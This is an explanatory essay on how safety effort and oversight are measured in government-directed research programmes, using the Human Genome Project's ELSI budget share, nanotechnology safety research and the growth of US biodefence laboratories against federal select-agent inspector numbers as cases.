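# Oversight and safety testing in large state-directed research programmes

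## What state-directed research programmes are and how their safety effort is measured

A state-directed research programme is research that a government funds and steers towards a goal it has chosen, whether public laboratories or contractors do the work. Governments have used such programmes to build reactors and weapons, send people into space, study dangerous pathogens, make vaccines and, more recently, develop artificial intelligence. Much of this work can hurt people when it goes wrong. The government that wants the result usually also decides how much to spend on identifying risks, who can investigate them, and whether anyone can stop the work. These arrangements can fall behind as a programme grows. Whether they did in a given case is partly a matter of judgement, but much of it can be checked against records of budgets, staff counts and legal powers.

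### Paying and steering

A programme must meet both parts of the definition. A drug company that funds its own trials is doing private research under regulation, because it works under heavy public rules but the state neither pays for the research nor picks the disease. An ordinary research grant doesn't qualify either, because the scientist chooses what to study, even though the state pays.

American law distinguishes grants from directed work fairly sharply. The U.S. Code (2021) reserves grants for cases where "substantial involvement is not expected" between the agency and the recipient. An agency that expects to be involved uses a cooperative agreement, and one that is buying something for the government's own use signs a procurement contract. The Department of Energy's *Grants/Contracts Differences* states that the applicant defines the scope of work under a grant, while the government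 defines it under a contract. Involvement is typically "substantial" when a federal employee moves resources between sub-projects or takes part in the research, but normal oversight does not count. Classified work requires a contract, so most secret weapons research is plainly directed work.

The paperwork is only a guide, because an agency can write a call for grant proposals so narrowly that the grants add up to a directed programme. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines "mission-oriented" innovation policy by its goal, as a co-ordinated package of measures aimed at well-defined objectives within a set time frame. That category is broader, since it includes market deployment and initiatives led by private bodies. The time frame is the useful part of the definition here, because a programme with a goal and a date has a reason to treat a safety delay as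 a setback, while a scientist on an open-ended grant mostly does not.

### Who does the checking

The sponsor is the part of government that sets the goal and supplies the money. The operator carries out the hazardous work. The overseer inspects, reviews or licenses what the operator does. Some writers use "oversight" much more widely. *Oversight of emerging science and technology* (Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RAND Europe, includes methods that stimulate a technology's development as well as methods that protect citizens from it. That definition may suit a general study of policy, but it is too wide for measuring safety effort because it would put a promotion budget and an inspection budget into the same total.

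Safety work has three layers. The operator's own safety staff are closest to the hazard. The International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), an expert panel under the auspices of the International Atomic Energy Agency, recommends that some of these staff sit outside the chain of command that runs the plant and report directly to the chief executive or chief operating officer. The second layer is independent testing. Safety testing means experiments, trials or analyses that aim to find out how a system can cause harm before its wider use, and it is independent when people other than the system's builders and managers run it. The outermost layer is external oversight, in which a body outside the operator reviews the work and may have legal power over it.

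Extra layers of oversight help little if they all share the same mistake. Before the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan had an advanced industry and an experienced regulator, and an international team had reviewed its regulatory system in 2007. INSAG traces the failure partly to an assumption, shared by all of these bodies, that Japanese plants were already safe enough. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, and a count of Japan's inspectors in 2010 would not have revealed it.

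### Safety share, oversight ratio and stop authority

The safety share is spending on safety divided by total programme spending over the same period. If a programme spends $8 million of its $100 million on safety, the share is 8 per cent. If it later spends $16 million out of $400 million, safety spending has doubled but the share has fallen to 4 per cent. People can therefore cite the same budgets to show that safety effort has risen or fallen.

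The oversight ratio divides the overseer's staff or budget by the size of what it oversees, such as laboratories, sites or programme spending. The denominator should include only what the overseer covers. Under the US Department of Energy's order *Independent Oversight Program* (5 August 2026), the department's internal inspection office covers most of its sites and contractors, but the head of the naval reactors programme runs that programme's own equivalent. Dividing the office's staff by the whole department's budget would therefore understate its coverage.

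Stop authority is the formal power to halt work or refuse approval until somebody resolves a safety concern. It is best recorded qualitatively, by asking who holds it, at what stage of the work, who can overrule them, and whether they have ever used it. INSAG assumes that a nuclear regulator can stop an operator that fails in its duty. The Department of Energy, which calls itself "a self-regulating agency", gives its inspection office weaker authority. When inspectors find an imminent danger, they can notify and argue, but the power to act lies with management. They must tell the responsible manager at once, and in writing within 24 hours. The manager must then act to reduce the risk and report upwards within five working days on what has happened. A manager who disagrees about the severity takes the dispute to a more senior official and the office's director.

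The same order shows why stop authority should be assessed together with independence, the degree to which an overseer's money, appointments and publications lie outside the operator's control. The inspection office is independent in that it runs no programmes and makes no policy, but it belongs to the department that sponsors the work. The managers under inspection check its findings for factual accuracy, and disagreements can go as high as the Deputy Secretary. The office must also coordinate with the organisations concerned before it briefs the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside body. Some of these arrangements are reasonable, since inspectors do get facts wrong, but they leave the office much less independent than a regulator with its own budget and its own right to publish.

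### A programme that grows fourfold

Suppose a programme spends $100 million a year and its overseer has 20 inspectors. Ten years later, the programme spends $400 million a year in constant prices and the overseer has 30 inspectors. The oversight ratio falls from 0.2 inspectors per million dollars to 0.075, which is 37.5 per cent of its original level.

The ratio may reflect neglect, but it isn't enough to establish it, because some of an overseer's work does not grow with the programme. Writing the rules, training the inspectors and keeping the register of licences take about as much work for forty laboratories as for ten. If half the work of the original 20 inspectors was fixed in this way, matching the old standard at four times the size takes 10 people for the fixed work and 40 for the rest, a total of 50 rather than 80. Better instruments can reduce the number further. If they let inspectors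 do the growing part of the job in half the time, that part takes 20 people instead of 40, and the overseer needs 30 in all, which is the number it has.

| Assumption about the overseer's work | Inspectors needed at $400 million | Oversight ratio, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| All of it grows with spending | 80 | 100% |
| Half is fixed | 50 | 62.5% |
| Half is fixed and the rest takes half the time | 30 | 37.5% |

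The same fall to 37.5 per cent could therefore mean a shortage of 50 inspectors or no shortage at all. Without a gain in efficiency, 30 inspectors would be enough only if at least five-sixths of the original workload were fixed. An agency that relies on such a strong claim should be able to show what the fixed work consists of.

Hazard does not necessarily follow spending either. If the extra $300 million went on one expensive telescope or on higher salaries, the danger may hardly have changed. If the number of hazardous laboratories doubled, from 10 to 20, while spending quadrupled, the oversight ratio counted per laboratory has fallen only to 75 per cent of its starting value. Danger can also increase without any change in the ratio, as when a programme moves from a mild pathogen to a lethal one at the same cost and in the same building. Counting the hazardous things is usually better than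 counting the money where the records permit it, as they partly do for American biodefence inspectors and laboratories.

### What "adequate" could mean

People who call a safety budget inadequate may be using quite different standards. The simplest is a fixed share of the programme's budget. If the sponsor promises to spend 5 per cent on safety, for example, anyone with the accounts can check whether the programme did so. But the percentage is usually set by convention, and meeting it does not show that it was high enough.

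Economists prefer a marginal standard, under which a sponsor should keep spending until a further dollar on safety reduces expected harm by less than a dollar. For example, a programme might spend $60 million a year on safety and still have an expected harm of $500 million a year. If spending 1 per cent more ($0.6 million) would cut that harm by 0.2 per cent ($1 million), the budget is too small. If it would cut the harm by only 0.1 per cent ($0.5 million), the budget is slightly too large. The answer depends on the elasticity, meaning the percentage fall in harm for each extra per cent of spending, which is rarely measured.

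The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works through a full version of this argument for a whole society facing a risk of extinction. If *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, his condition for the best level of spending is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *η* is the elasticity of the risk with respect to spending, *δ* is the size of the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. With rough lower bounds of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, the right-hand side comes to 1.8 per cent, so a society could justify spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP. This counts only people now alive and puts no value on future generations.

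The best share varies greatly with the inputs. In Jones's fuller model it is 15.8 per cent of GDP on his central assumptions, 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is half as large, and zero in some scenarios where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones does not claim to know the exact figure. These are shares of national income, so they cannot serve as a target for one programme's safety share, but the same reasoning applies. Judging that a programme spent too little at the margin requires estimates of the harm at stake and of how much extra spending would have reduced it.

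Another possible standard is whether the programme kept its risk below a tolerable ceiling, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a release that harms people outside the site. This can demand more than the marginal standard if meeting the ceiling is expensive, or less if cheap improvements remain after the programme has met it. Applying it requires a stated ceiling and a believable estimate of the risk, and a record without accidents is poor evidence for that estimate. A laboratory whose true risk was ten times the ceiling, or 1 in 1,000 a year, would still have about a 97 per cent chance of operating for thirty years without an accident.

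Where a sponsor set a fixed share of the budget for safety and published accounts, historical records can show whether the programme met it. They seldom show whether a larger safety budget would have been worth its cost, because nobody recorded how much extra spending would have reduced risk. The case for more spending can still be strong for a single decision, such as a manager's refusal of engineers' written request for a cheap remedy to a known fault. On tolerable risk, documents usually show at most whether a programme met its own limit by its own estimate. It is easier to establish whether oversight kept pace with the programme's growth and whether anyone with the authority to stop work used it. These findings are informative, though they don't show whether the safety effort was adequate in the economist's sense.

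### Which programmes leave records, and who defines the figures

Accidents lead to inquiries and reports that would not otherwise exist. After Fukushima, INSAG could draw on a report by the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency and on an investigation commission of the Japanese parliament. Nobody had a reason to convene a commission on a plant that ran without an accident through the same years. Relying on inquiries can therefore mislead readers about what causes accidents. Suppose that 80 of every 100 programmes had thin oversight and that it made no difference to accidents. About 80 of every 100 accident inquiries would still report thin oversight, and a reader of inquiries would conclude that it had caused the accidents. The remedy is to compare these programmes with others that grew just as fast without an accident, but those have the poorest records.

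Studies that choose their cases in other ways have a similar problem. Gunashekar and colleagues gathered candidates by asking experts around the world and searching online, then chose ten with Wellcome, the foundation that funded the study. The cases range from recombinant DNA to mobile banking in Kenya. This is a reasonable way to collect lessons, but it can't be used to estimate how often oversight fails.

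The programmes documented well enough to examine include American genomics, nanotechnology, biodefence and nuclear research, the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, NASA, Chinese biotechnology, vaccine development, military programmes, and the government AI programmes of late 2026. These are the visible programmes, and they may not be typical.

Another bias arises because agencies decide what to call safety spending. Suppose a $100 million programme spends $4 million on safety staff and $6 million on ventilation for a laboratory that could not legally open without it. Its safety share is 4 per cent if only the staff are counted and 10 per cent if the ventilation is included. Similar disputes arise over what counts as safety research. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015) notes that total government spending on research can also be measured in different ways,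 either by surveying the bodies that do the work about what they spent or by adding up what the budget allocates. The two totals can differ for the same year, so a safety share is of little use if its numerator comes from one method and its denominator from the other.

Ratings of performance have the same weakness. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reports on a review of nuclear cleanup sites (not research programmes) by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress. The auditors found that the Department of Energy had not defined what makes a contractor's internal assurance system effective. Contractors at Hanford and Idaho held "effective" ratings despite poor performance and safety issues. The department's order of August 2026 directs its inspection office not to duplicate work that falls under these contractor systems, or to repeat topics that others assessed in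 the previous twelve months or plan to assess in the next twelve. The office may still examine whether a contractor's system works, but that is hard when the department has not defined effectiveness.

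## Fixed budget shares for safety research in genomics and nanotechnology

A sponsor can fix safety research's share of a programme's budget in advance to try to keep it from lagging as the programme grows. The safety money then rises with the budget, and nobody has to argue for it each year. The alternative is residual funding, where safety research gets whatever is left after the programme has paid for everything else.

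Suppose a programme has $100 million and spends $95 million on laboratories and equipment and $5 million on safety research. If the budget falls by 4 per cent and the laboratories' costs stay the same, safety research gets $1 million if it is funded from what is left over, or $4.8 million if 5 per cent of the budget is reserved for it. Leftover funding can also shrink when the budget grows. If the budget doubles and the laboratories use $198 million of it, $2 million is left for safety, compared with $10 million under a reserved share. A programme that comes in under budget could in principle spend more on safety if safety research receives the leftover money, but that money usually goes to more equipment.

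The Human Genome Project, the American-led effort to map and sequence human DNA between 1990 and 2003, is the best-known test of a reserved share. Its two American sponsors, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, set money aside for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). This is safety research only in a loose sense, because the concern was more that insurers, employers or doctors would misuse the findings than that a laboratory would have an accident.

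### Who set the share, and what it came to

James Watson, the first head of the NIH genome programme, announced the share at a press conference in October 1988, in reply to a reporter's question. *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst 1996) says that Watson set aside 3 to 5 per cent "unilaterally", and that the congressional subcommittee that funded the NIH was as surprised as the scientists. Juengst ran the ELSI branch at the NIH from 1990 to 1994, so he was well informed but also had a stake in the programme.

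According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), the NIH share rose from 3 per cent to 5 per cent in 1991, and Congress passed a law in 1993 that required "not less than 5 percent". The Department of Energy settled on 3 per cent after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials on the issue at a 1989 hearing.

Watson gave his figure in answer to a reporter, so it probably did not come from an estimate of expected harm. People close to the programme suggested very different figures. Watson later suggested spending could reach 10 per cent by 1996, according to Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant who reviewed the programme's early years. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the programme's advisory group, thought 5 per cent absurdly low and asked, "What about 50:50?"

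The table compares ELSI spending with the budgets it came from. The genome budgets for the 1990s are from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Human Genome Project Funding*. The ELSI totals to 1999 are from ERPEG (2000), a group of outside experts that the two agencies appointed to review the grants. The other ELSI figures, and the budgets from 2018 on, are from Dolan and colleagues.

| Fiscal year and sponsor | Budget used for comparison | ELSI spending | Share |
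|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, NIH | $59.5m (genome project) | $1.57m | 2.6% |
| 1990–1999, NIH | $1,440.8m (genome project) | over $58m | about 4.0% |
| 1990–1999, Department of Energy | $656.2m (genome project) | about $18.2m | 2.8% |
| 2018, NIH | $391m (outside grants) | $21m | 5.4% |
| 2019, NIH | $405m (outside grants) | $21m | 5.2% |
| 2020, NIH | $430m (outside grants) | $22m | 5.1% |
| 2021, NIH | $437m (outside grants) | $23m | 5.3% |

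The NIH probably met its 5 per cent commitment in the 1990s, although $58 million was less than 5 per cent of the genome project's total budget. The NIH applied the percentage only to the money it gave out in grants, while the total also covered other things, including the institute's own laboratories. If grants made up about four-fifths of the total, $58 million would be 5 per cent of them. Calculating the 5 per cent from the total budget instead of the grants could change the amount by more than $10 million over the decade.

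Funding grew with the programme, as a reserved share should, and reached $23.53 million by fiscal year 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The minimum also seems to have become the norm. From 2018 to 2021 the NIH share never rose above 5.4 per cent, although the law set no upper limit.

Under a fixed percentage, funding for safety research falls as a project winds down. The Department of Energy's genome budget fell from $90.1 million in 2002 to $64.2 million in 2003, as the sequencing finished, so a 3 per cent share fell from $2.7 million to $1.9 million. Yet the project's results were only then beginning to reach clinics in quantity, when the harms that worried ELSI researchers would be expected to appear. The department eventually closed its ELSI programme, while the NIH programme, backed by the 1993 law,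 is still running.

### What the money bought

By early 2000 the NIH had supported more than 190 ELSI research and education projects and the Department of Energy more than 95. ERPEG judged that some of the early projects did little beyond identifying issues and stimulating discussion among ELSI researchers. Later projects achieved more. A consortium on cancer genetics produced testing protocols and guidance on the care of people with inherited risks, and preliminary ELSI studies led to a workshop that changed how geneticists viewed consent for research on stored tissue. Lawyers funded by the Department of Energy drafted a model genetic privacy law, which influenced bills in several states.

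This work would probably not have received as much money in open competition. ERPEG reports that reviewers had consistently given ELSI applications lower scores than other NIH applications. Defenders of the reserved share can cite this as a reason for it, since social research would have lost to sequencing, while sceptics can say that the share protected weaker work from the usual test. ERPEG leans towards the first reading. It attributes the low scores partly to the review panels, which the NIH assembled afresh each time and which had to judge projects that mixed genetics, law and anthropology. It proposed a standing panel with the right expertise, which would have kept a quality test without making ELSI compete with sequencing.

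The fixed share did not guarantee enough staff to run the programme. ERPEG found that the NIH side had been "severely understaffed for a number of years", until it added a third programme director in 1999. The Department of Energy's side had one person, who also oversaw two other programmes. Neither agency had a system for tracking what grantees published after their grants ended, when most findings come out. Grant money could rise by formula, but staff posts were funded from other budgets. In the mid-1990s Francis Collins, Watson's successor, paid for two professional staff for the ELSI advisory group out of money meant for his own new laboratories.

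### Whether anyone had to use the results

The most serious complaint was that no process existed for turning ELSI findings into policy recommendations, as a committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 1992. Hanna called this the basic flaw in the programme's design, which gave it "no authority to affect policy and no clear route" for passing on what it learned. The grantees wrote for academic journals, which few legislators read. At a hearing in 1991, Representative Bob Wise asked the director of the NIH how a useful legislative proposal from an ELSI study would reach Congress. She replied that the reports were available to everyone and that a specific proposal would go up through the health department and perhaps to the White House, but that to her knowledge none had yet done so.

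The programme came closest to safety testing in the strict sense with its work on cystic fibrosis screening. Researchers had found the gene, and companies could soon offer a test to healthy people who might carry it, but nobody knew whether mass testing would frighten or stigmatise them. The ELSI advisory group held a workshop in September 1990, the NIH invited applications in April 1991, and eight institutions received a total of $1 million late that year for trials starting in 1992. By August 1992, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that the test was quickly entering medical practice. By early 1993, while the trials were still running, the test's price had dropped, it detected 90 to 95 per cent of carriers, and much of the argument had died down. Hanna thought the trials would help counsellors but contribute little to the policy debate.

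This seems mostly right about the timing, though Juengst notes in the programme's favour that the main professional society for human genetics endorsed the trials and urged doctors to be cautious about carrier testing until they were complete. The grant programme had therefore helped to produce a recommendation to wait, although it had no power to delay a test itself. The recommendation was not binding, and companies could still sell the test. Both Hanna and Juengst recognise that the trials also set a precedent for measuring the psychological effects of a genetic test as well as its accuracy. Other NIH institutes adopted this practice.

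Employment law is a better example for the defenders, because the outcome changed after the critics had written. In 1991 the ELSI advisory group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal law against disability discrimination at work, to extend that law's protection to people with genetic risks. The commission adopted none of the group's recommendations in its final regulations, arguing that a test for future risk does not identify an existing disability. Hanna cites this as a worthwhile effort that failed. But the effort had started a three-year argument among the commission, ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department, and by 1995 the commission had agreed that the law covered all genetic testing before employment.

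Juengst generalises from such episodes, calling the programme an "un-commission", a scattered community of funded experts who advise whichever body is deciding, through reports, testimony or personal contact. His best evidence is that the grantees, not the official advisory group, did most of the work. His account is weaker on reliability, because informal access can work very well but a sponsor can't plan on it. One of his examples is a report on genetics and health insurance, which the group's chair explained to Hillary Clinton between courses at an awards dinner. Its recommendations went into the administration's 1993 health reform bill, which failed.

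Dolan and colleagues list the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how health insurers and employers use genetic information, among the concrete policy outcomes of ELSI research. This is the largest claim made for the programme, and it calls for some care because the lead author works at a centre that the programme funds. The link is plausible, since ELSI research gave legislators evidence to use. ERPEG's list of selected ELSI publications includes a 1992 paper on discrimination as a consequence of genetic testing, which other papers had cited 138 times by January 2000, and a 1995 paper calling for reform of health insurance. But the Office of Technology Assessment and the insurance industry were studying the same problem, and the act came eighteen years after the first grants. ELSI research very probably contributed to the law, but it is much harder to say whether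 Congress would have passed something similar without it.

### Who controlled the agenda

Critics also doubted that researchers could be independent while the genome project paid them, and Watson's own remarks encouraged the suspicion. *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, an account of a later ethics programme, quotes him as saying of ELSI, "It kept us from being attacked." Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the advisory group, reported that he said at a meeting that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". That is one person's report, and people who worked with him on ELSI told Hanna that he believed in the programme.

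Juengst replies that the grants had the same protections as other academic science. Researchers outside government chose their own questions, and other academics judged the proposals. Several grantees later criticised the genome project directly, including the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, who wrote about how it set its priorities. A geneticist at one review meeting said ELSI was the only federal science programme he had seen that funded its own critics.

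Juengst concedes that this freedom was limited. The programme took the value of the genome project for granted, so it would not pay for a study of whether the money would be better spent elsewhere. Because researchers chose the questions, the sponsor also could not be sure that anyone would study the most urgent one. Even in 2020, 68 per cent of ELSI funding went to projects that investigators had proposed themselves. The features that kept the research independent also made it slow and hard to direct, and I don't think a larger share of the budget would have changed that.

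The advisory group came closer to speaking independently than any other part of the programme, but it did not last. Early in 1996 Collins vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned in February, citing interference in the group's budget and position statements. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". He and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned an outside evaluation, which found the group's mandate too broad for any single body and recommended splitting up its work. The remaining members resigned, and the group's policy work had ended by 1997.

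Dolan and colleagues offer two readings of this without choosing between them. In one, Collins used the evaluation to get rid of a group whose agenda did not match the NIH's. In the other, he moved its policy role to better-placed bodies, such as the advisory committee on genetic testing that the health secretary chartered in 1998. The second reading has some support, since the evaluators had asked for a committee at that level. But the groups that later advised the ELSI programme itself mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities, and few of the new policy bodies were truly independent of the NIH. The law protected the 5 per cent share, which continued throughout, but not the people who were using the money to form a view.

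In 1992, the House committee had proposed using part of the ELSI grant funds for an advisory commission that would make recommendations in its own name. A reserved share can fund such a body as easily as it can fund research. Congress fixed the percentage but left out the commission.

### Nanotechnology and the problem of labels

Other governments copied the practice of reserving a share. In 2001, the Dutch government set aside 4 per cent of a €189 million genomics budget, about €7.6 million, for research on social and ethical questions. Dolan and colleagues report that Norway's biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes have allocated between 2 and 5 per cent to similar work.

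A budget share of this kind can miss much of the danger in nanotechnology, which makes and uses materials measured in billionths of a metre. Very small particles may behave differently in a lung or a river from the same substance in bulk, and it takes toxicology to find out. A programme could meet its 5 per cent commitment by funding work on law, ethics and public dialogue without ever testing whether a particle is poisonous.

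The US National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates research across many federal agencies. It reports their spending on environmental, health and safety research as a separate category, but no percentage is reserved for it in advance. The total depends on which projects the agencies choose to fund and how they classify them. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, did its own count of the government's projects and found far less directly relevant safety research than the government claimed.

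Such a gap can arise without any dishonesty. A project that uses nanoparticles to remove arsenic from drinking water is environmental research and concerns health, but it may produce no evidence about how the particles affect the people who make them or drink the water.

A legal minimum would probably make the labelling problem worse, because counting a doubtful project as safety research would help an agency to comply. The ELSI programme shows how much a label can cover. ERPEG's review includes school curricula, television series and an online database of genetic conditions for clinicians, and in 2020 about $4 million of the $22 million went on training. The programme funded this work openly, as education was one of its stated aims, but the 5 per cent therefore overstates the share spent on research into how genetic information can harm people.

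A reserved share fixes how much money safety research receives. For that money to fund relevant work, someone outside the programme needs to define what counts as safety research and check the projects against that definition. A separate duty is needed to get the results used. ELSI researchers could publish whatever they found, but nobody in the genome project had to reply. Dolan and colleagues recommend that funders state clearly who is responsible for making the research usable by policymakers. A stronger version would oblige a named official to answer each important finding by a set date, as Department of Energy managers must when an inspector reports an imminent danger.

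## Inspectors and laboratory growth in American biodefence research

Congress tied ELSI funding to the NIH genome budget, so the two rose together. Nothing similar tied the number of inspectors to the number of American laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, and those laboratories multiplied after 2001. The effect on oversight is easier to measure than in most programmes because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, counted both the inspectors and the laboratories.

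The growth in laboratories began after someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two senators and members of the media in September and October 2001, causing the first American cases of anthrax from bioterrorism. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), the biodefence programmes that followed amounted to $1 billion a year in new research. In August 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, was the only culprit. Fort Detrick had housed the American biological weapons programme until 1969. The allegation never came to trial. If it was correct, the attack came from inside the kind of laboratory that the government then paid to build in large numbers.

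### Construction without a national plan

Level 3 laboratories handle agents that can cause serious or fatal illness and may spread through the air, such as anthrax bacteria. Level 4 laboratories handle exotic agents such as the Ebola virus, and their staff use sealed cabinets or wear pressurised suits. Each sponsor decided for itself how many of these laboratories it needed. The NIH's infectious disease institute paid for 13 regional level 3 laboratories at universities, and states used public health money to build their own. By 2009, the NIH, the Department of Homeland Security and the Army each had a new level 4 laboratory planned or under way at Fort Detrick alone.

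GAO considered the initial lack of a plan understandable, but complained that more than seven years later it could find no government-wide estimate of how many laboratories the country needed, or where.

For most of the previous fifty years, only two American organisations had level 4 laboratories. By June 2009 the country had seven in operation, and projects in progress would bring the total to 13. The number of level 3 laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. University laboratories accounted for the largest part of the increase, rising from 120 to 474, while federal ones rose from 130 to 395. These figures cover only laboratories registered to hold certain listed pathogens, and nobody knew how many level 3 laboratories the country had in all.

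### How the select agent rules work

The Federal Select Agent Program is the main overseer. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the government has listed as severe potential threats to public health or agriculture. The first rules, which Congress authorised in 1996 after the Oklahoma City bombing, covered only transfers between laboratories. A 2002 law extended them to possession and use. A division of the CDC oversees agents that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) oversees those that threaten animals and plants.

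An organisation must register before it can hold a select agent. It names a responsible official and submits plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues the first certificate, which lasts up to three years, and again before each renewal. The CDC division also visits when an organisation adds an agent, a laboratory or a procedure that needs checking, and inspectors may arrive unannounced. The programme can stop work by refusing, suspending or revoking a registration.

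Between visits, inspectors depend heavily on what laboratories tell them. Organisations must report a theft, loss or release, but Texas A&M University failed to report exposures to select agents in 2006. The CDC suspended the university's select agent research the following year. An individual can also keep an incident from his own institution. In December 2001, before the stricter rules, a colleague told Ivins that she might have been exposed to anthrax spores. He took samples in the office area and decontaminated her desk, but did not record the incident or tell his superiors. Experts whom GAO consulted thought it highly probable that many incidents with no serious consequences go unreported.

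An organisation that breaks the rules can be fined up to $500,000 per violation, and an individual up to $250,000. By April 2009 the CDC division had referred 48 entities to the health department's inspector general, who had fined 13 of them a total of $1,997,000, or about $154,000 each. The Agriculture Department had fined nine of the 39 entities or unregistered people referred for investigation, for a total of $547,500. Roughly a quarter of referrals had ended in a fine, which could mean that most violations were minor or that enforcement was weak. Because an honest report of an accident could start an investigation, laboratories have some reason not to report one.

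The rules also limited what inspectors could achieve. In a 2008 review of security at five level 4 laboratories, GAO found that the CDC had approved two with weak perimeter controls. The other three had all or nearly all of the controls, but only because the agencies that owned or controlled them imposed extra requirements. More inspectors applying the same rules would presumably have approved the same two laboratories.

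### The oversight ratio from 2004 to 2008

GAO's figures for the CDC division show how far the laboratories outgrew their overseer. The inspector counts include both federal employees and contractors.

| Year | Division's budget | Inspectors | Registered organisations | Registered level 3 laboratories | People cleared for access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $14.2m | 25 | 150 | 415 | 8,335 |
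| 2005 | $13.5m | 29 | 210 | 782 | 9,603 |
| 2006 | $13.0m | 31 | 237 | 1,086 | 10,134 |
| 2007 | $14.3m | 27 | 238 | 1,176 | 10,473 |
| 2008 | $12.1m | 28 | 242 | 1,362 | 10,365 |

The oversight ratio fell at very different rates depending on what it counts.

| Year | Inspectors per 100 laboratories | Budget per laboratory | Inspectors per 100 organisations | Inspectors per 1,000 people cleared |
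|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 6.0 | $34,200 | 16.7 | 3.0 |
| 2005 | 3.7 | $17,300 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 2.9 | $12,000 | 13.1 | 3.1 |
| 2007 | 2.3 | $12,200 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| 2008 | 2.1 | $8,900 | 11.6 | 2.7 |

The number of inspectors per laboratory fell by about two-thirds in four years. The number per organisation fell by about 30 per cent, and the number per cleared person fell by only 10 per cent. The budget per laboratory fell by almost three-quarters, and by more after adjusting for inflation.

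Whether to measure growth by laboratories or by people cleared depends on what takes up an inspector's time. Some of the work is fixed, meaning it doesn't grow with the programme, as in the earlier example of a programme that grows fourfold. If the rest rose with the number of laboratories, 28 inspectors could have kept up the standard of 2004 only if about 95 per cent of the original work was fixed, which is hard to believe. If the rest rose with the number of people cleared, only about half of the original work would have had to be fixed.

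The measures that show less growth have some merit. An organisation could count a suite of rooms as one laboratory or as several, so part of the apparent tripling may reflect how laboratories were counted. The number of people cleared per registered laboratory fell from 20 to fewer than eight, which suggests that much the same workforce had spread into more rooms. This figure is rough because it includes people cleared for level 2 laboratories. Renewal inspections are also done by organisation, and 242 organisations on a three-year cycle require about 81 a year.

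But new laboratories could trigger extra visits, and the average organisation had twice as many laboratories to inspect in 2008 as in 2004, so the fall per organisation probably understates the strain on inspectors. GAO found no evaluation of how the extra work and smaller budget had affected the quality of oversight. The figures show that inspectors were spread more thinly, but not what they missed as a result.

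On the agricultural side, the number of level 3 laboratories registered with APHIS barely changed, from 290 in 2004 to 281 in 2008, while the time APHIS spent on inspections rose from three staff-years to five. By 2008 APHIS had about $14,900 for each registered laboratory, compared with $8,900 at the CDC division, though the two budgets cover somewhat different work. No formula tied either budget to workload, and APHIS gained resources with almost no growth to oversee while the CDC division lost them.

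Together the two overseers had $16.3 million in 2008, equal to about 1.6 per cent of the $1 billion a year in new research. This figure excludes what the laboratories spent on their own safety staff and equipment, and includes money for inspecting laboratories outside the biodefence programme, so it does not measure the share of the programme's spending that went to safety.

### Nobody responsible for the total risk

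Even a well-staffed select agent programme would have covered only part of the hazard. Its rules applied to listed pathogens, because Congress wrote them mainly to keep weapons material from terrorists. A laboratory working with unlisted pathogens such as West Nile virus or hantavirus could need level 3 precautions and still fall outside the programme. The NIH had separate guidelines for institutions that altered DNA and received its funding. The federal workplace safety agency inspected private employers but had no authority over state and local government staff.

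GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies, and none was responsible for knowing how many high-containment laboratories existed. The select agent rules required each organisation to assess its own laboratories, and nobody combined the assessments. Intelligence officials told GAO that after another anthrax attack they would need to know where the unregistered laboratories were. A scientist could take a small quantity of a select agent to one of them and grow more.

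In 2009 GAO recommended that the National Security Advisor pick a single body to estimate how many laboratories the country needed, their total risk and the oversight they required. According to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), the White House's national security staff eventually replied that this was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security". When GAO asked what criteria they had used, the staff referred it to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials there thought a single assessment of all the laboratories would be too broad and cumbersome, though they supported regular reviews of biodefence research needs.

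OSTP also disputed that the laboratories had multiplied or that the overall risk had grown. On the first point GAO had the better evidence, since registered laboratories had gone from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010. On the second, GAO appealed to probability. Each laboratory has some chance of an accident, so adding laboratories raises the chance of an accident somewhere. If *n* laboratories each have an independent yearly chance *p* of a serious release, the chance of at least one release in a year is

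1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a figure used only for illustration, the chance would be 4.1 per cent a year with 415 laboratories and 12.7 per cent with 1,362. The risk at each of the 1,362 laboratories would have to fall to about 1 in 33,000 to bring the total back to 4.1 per cent.

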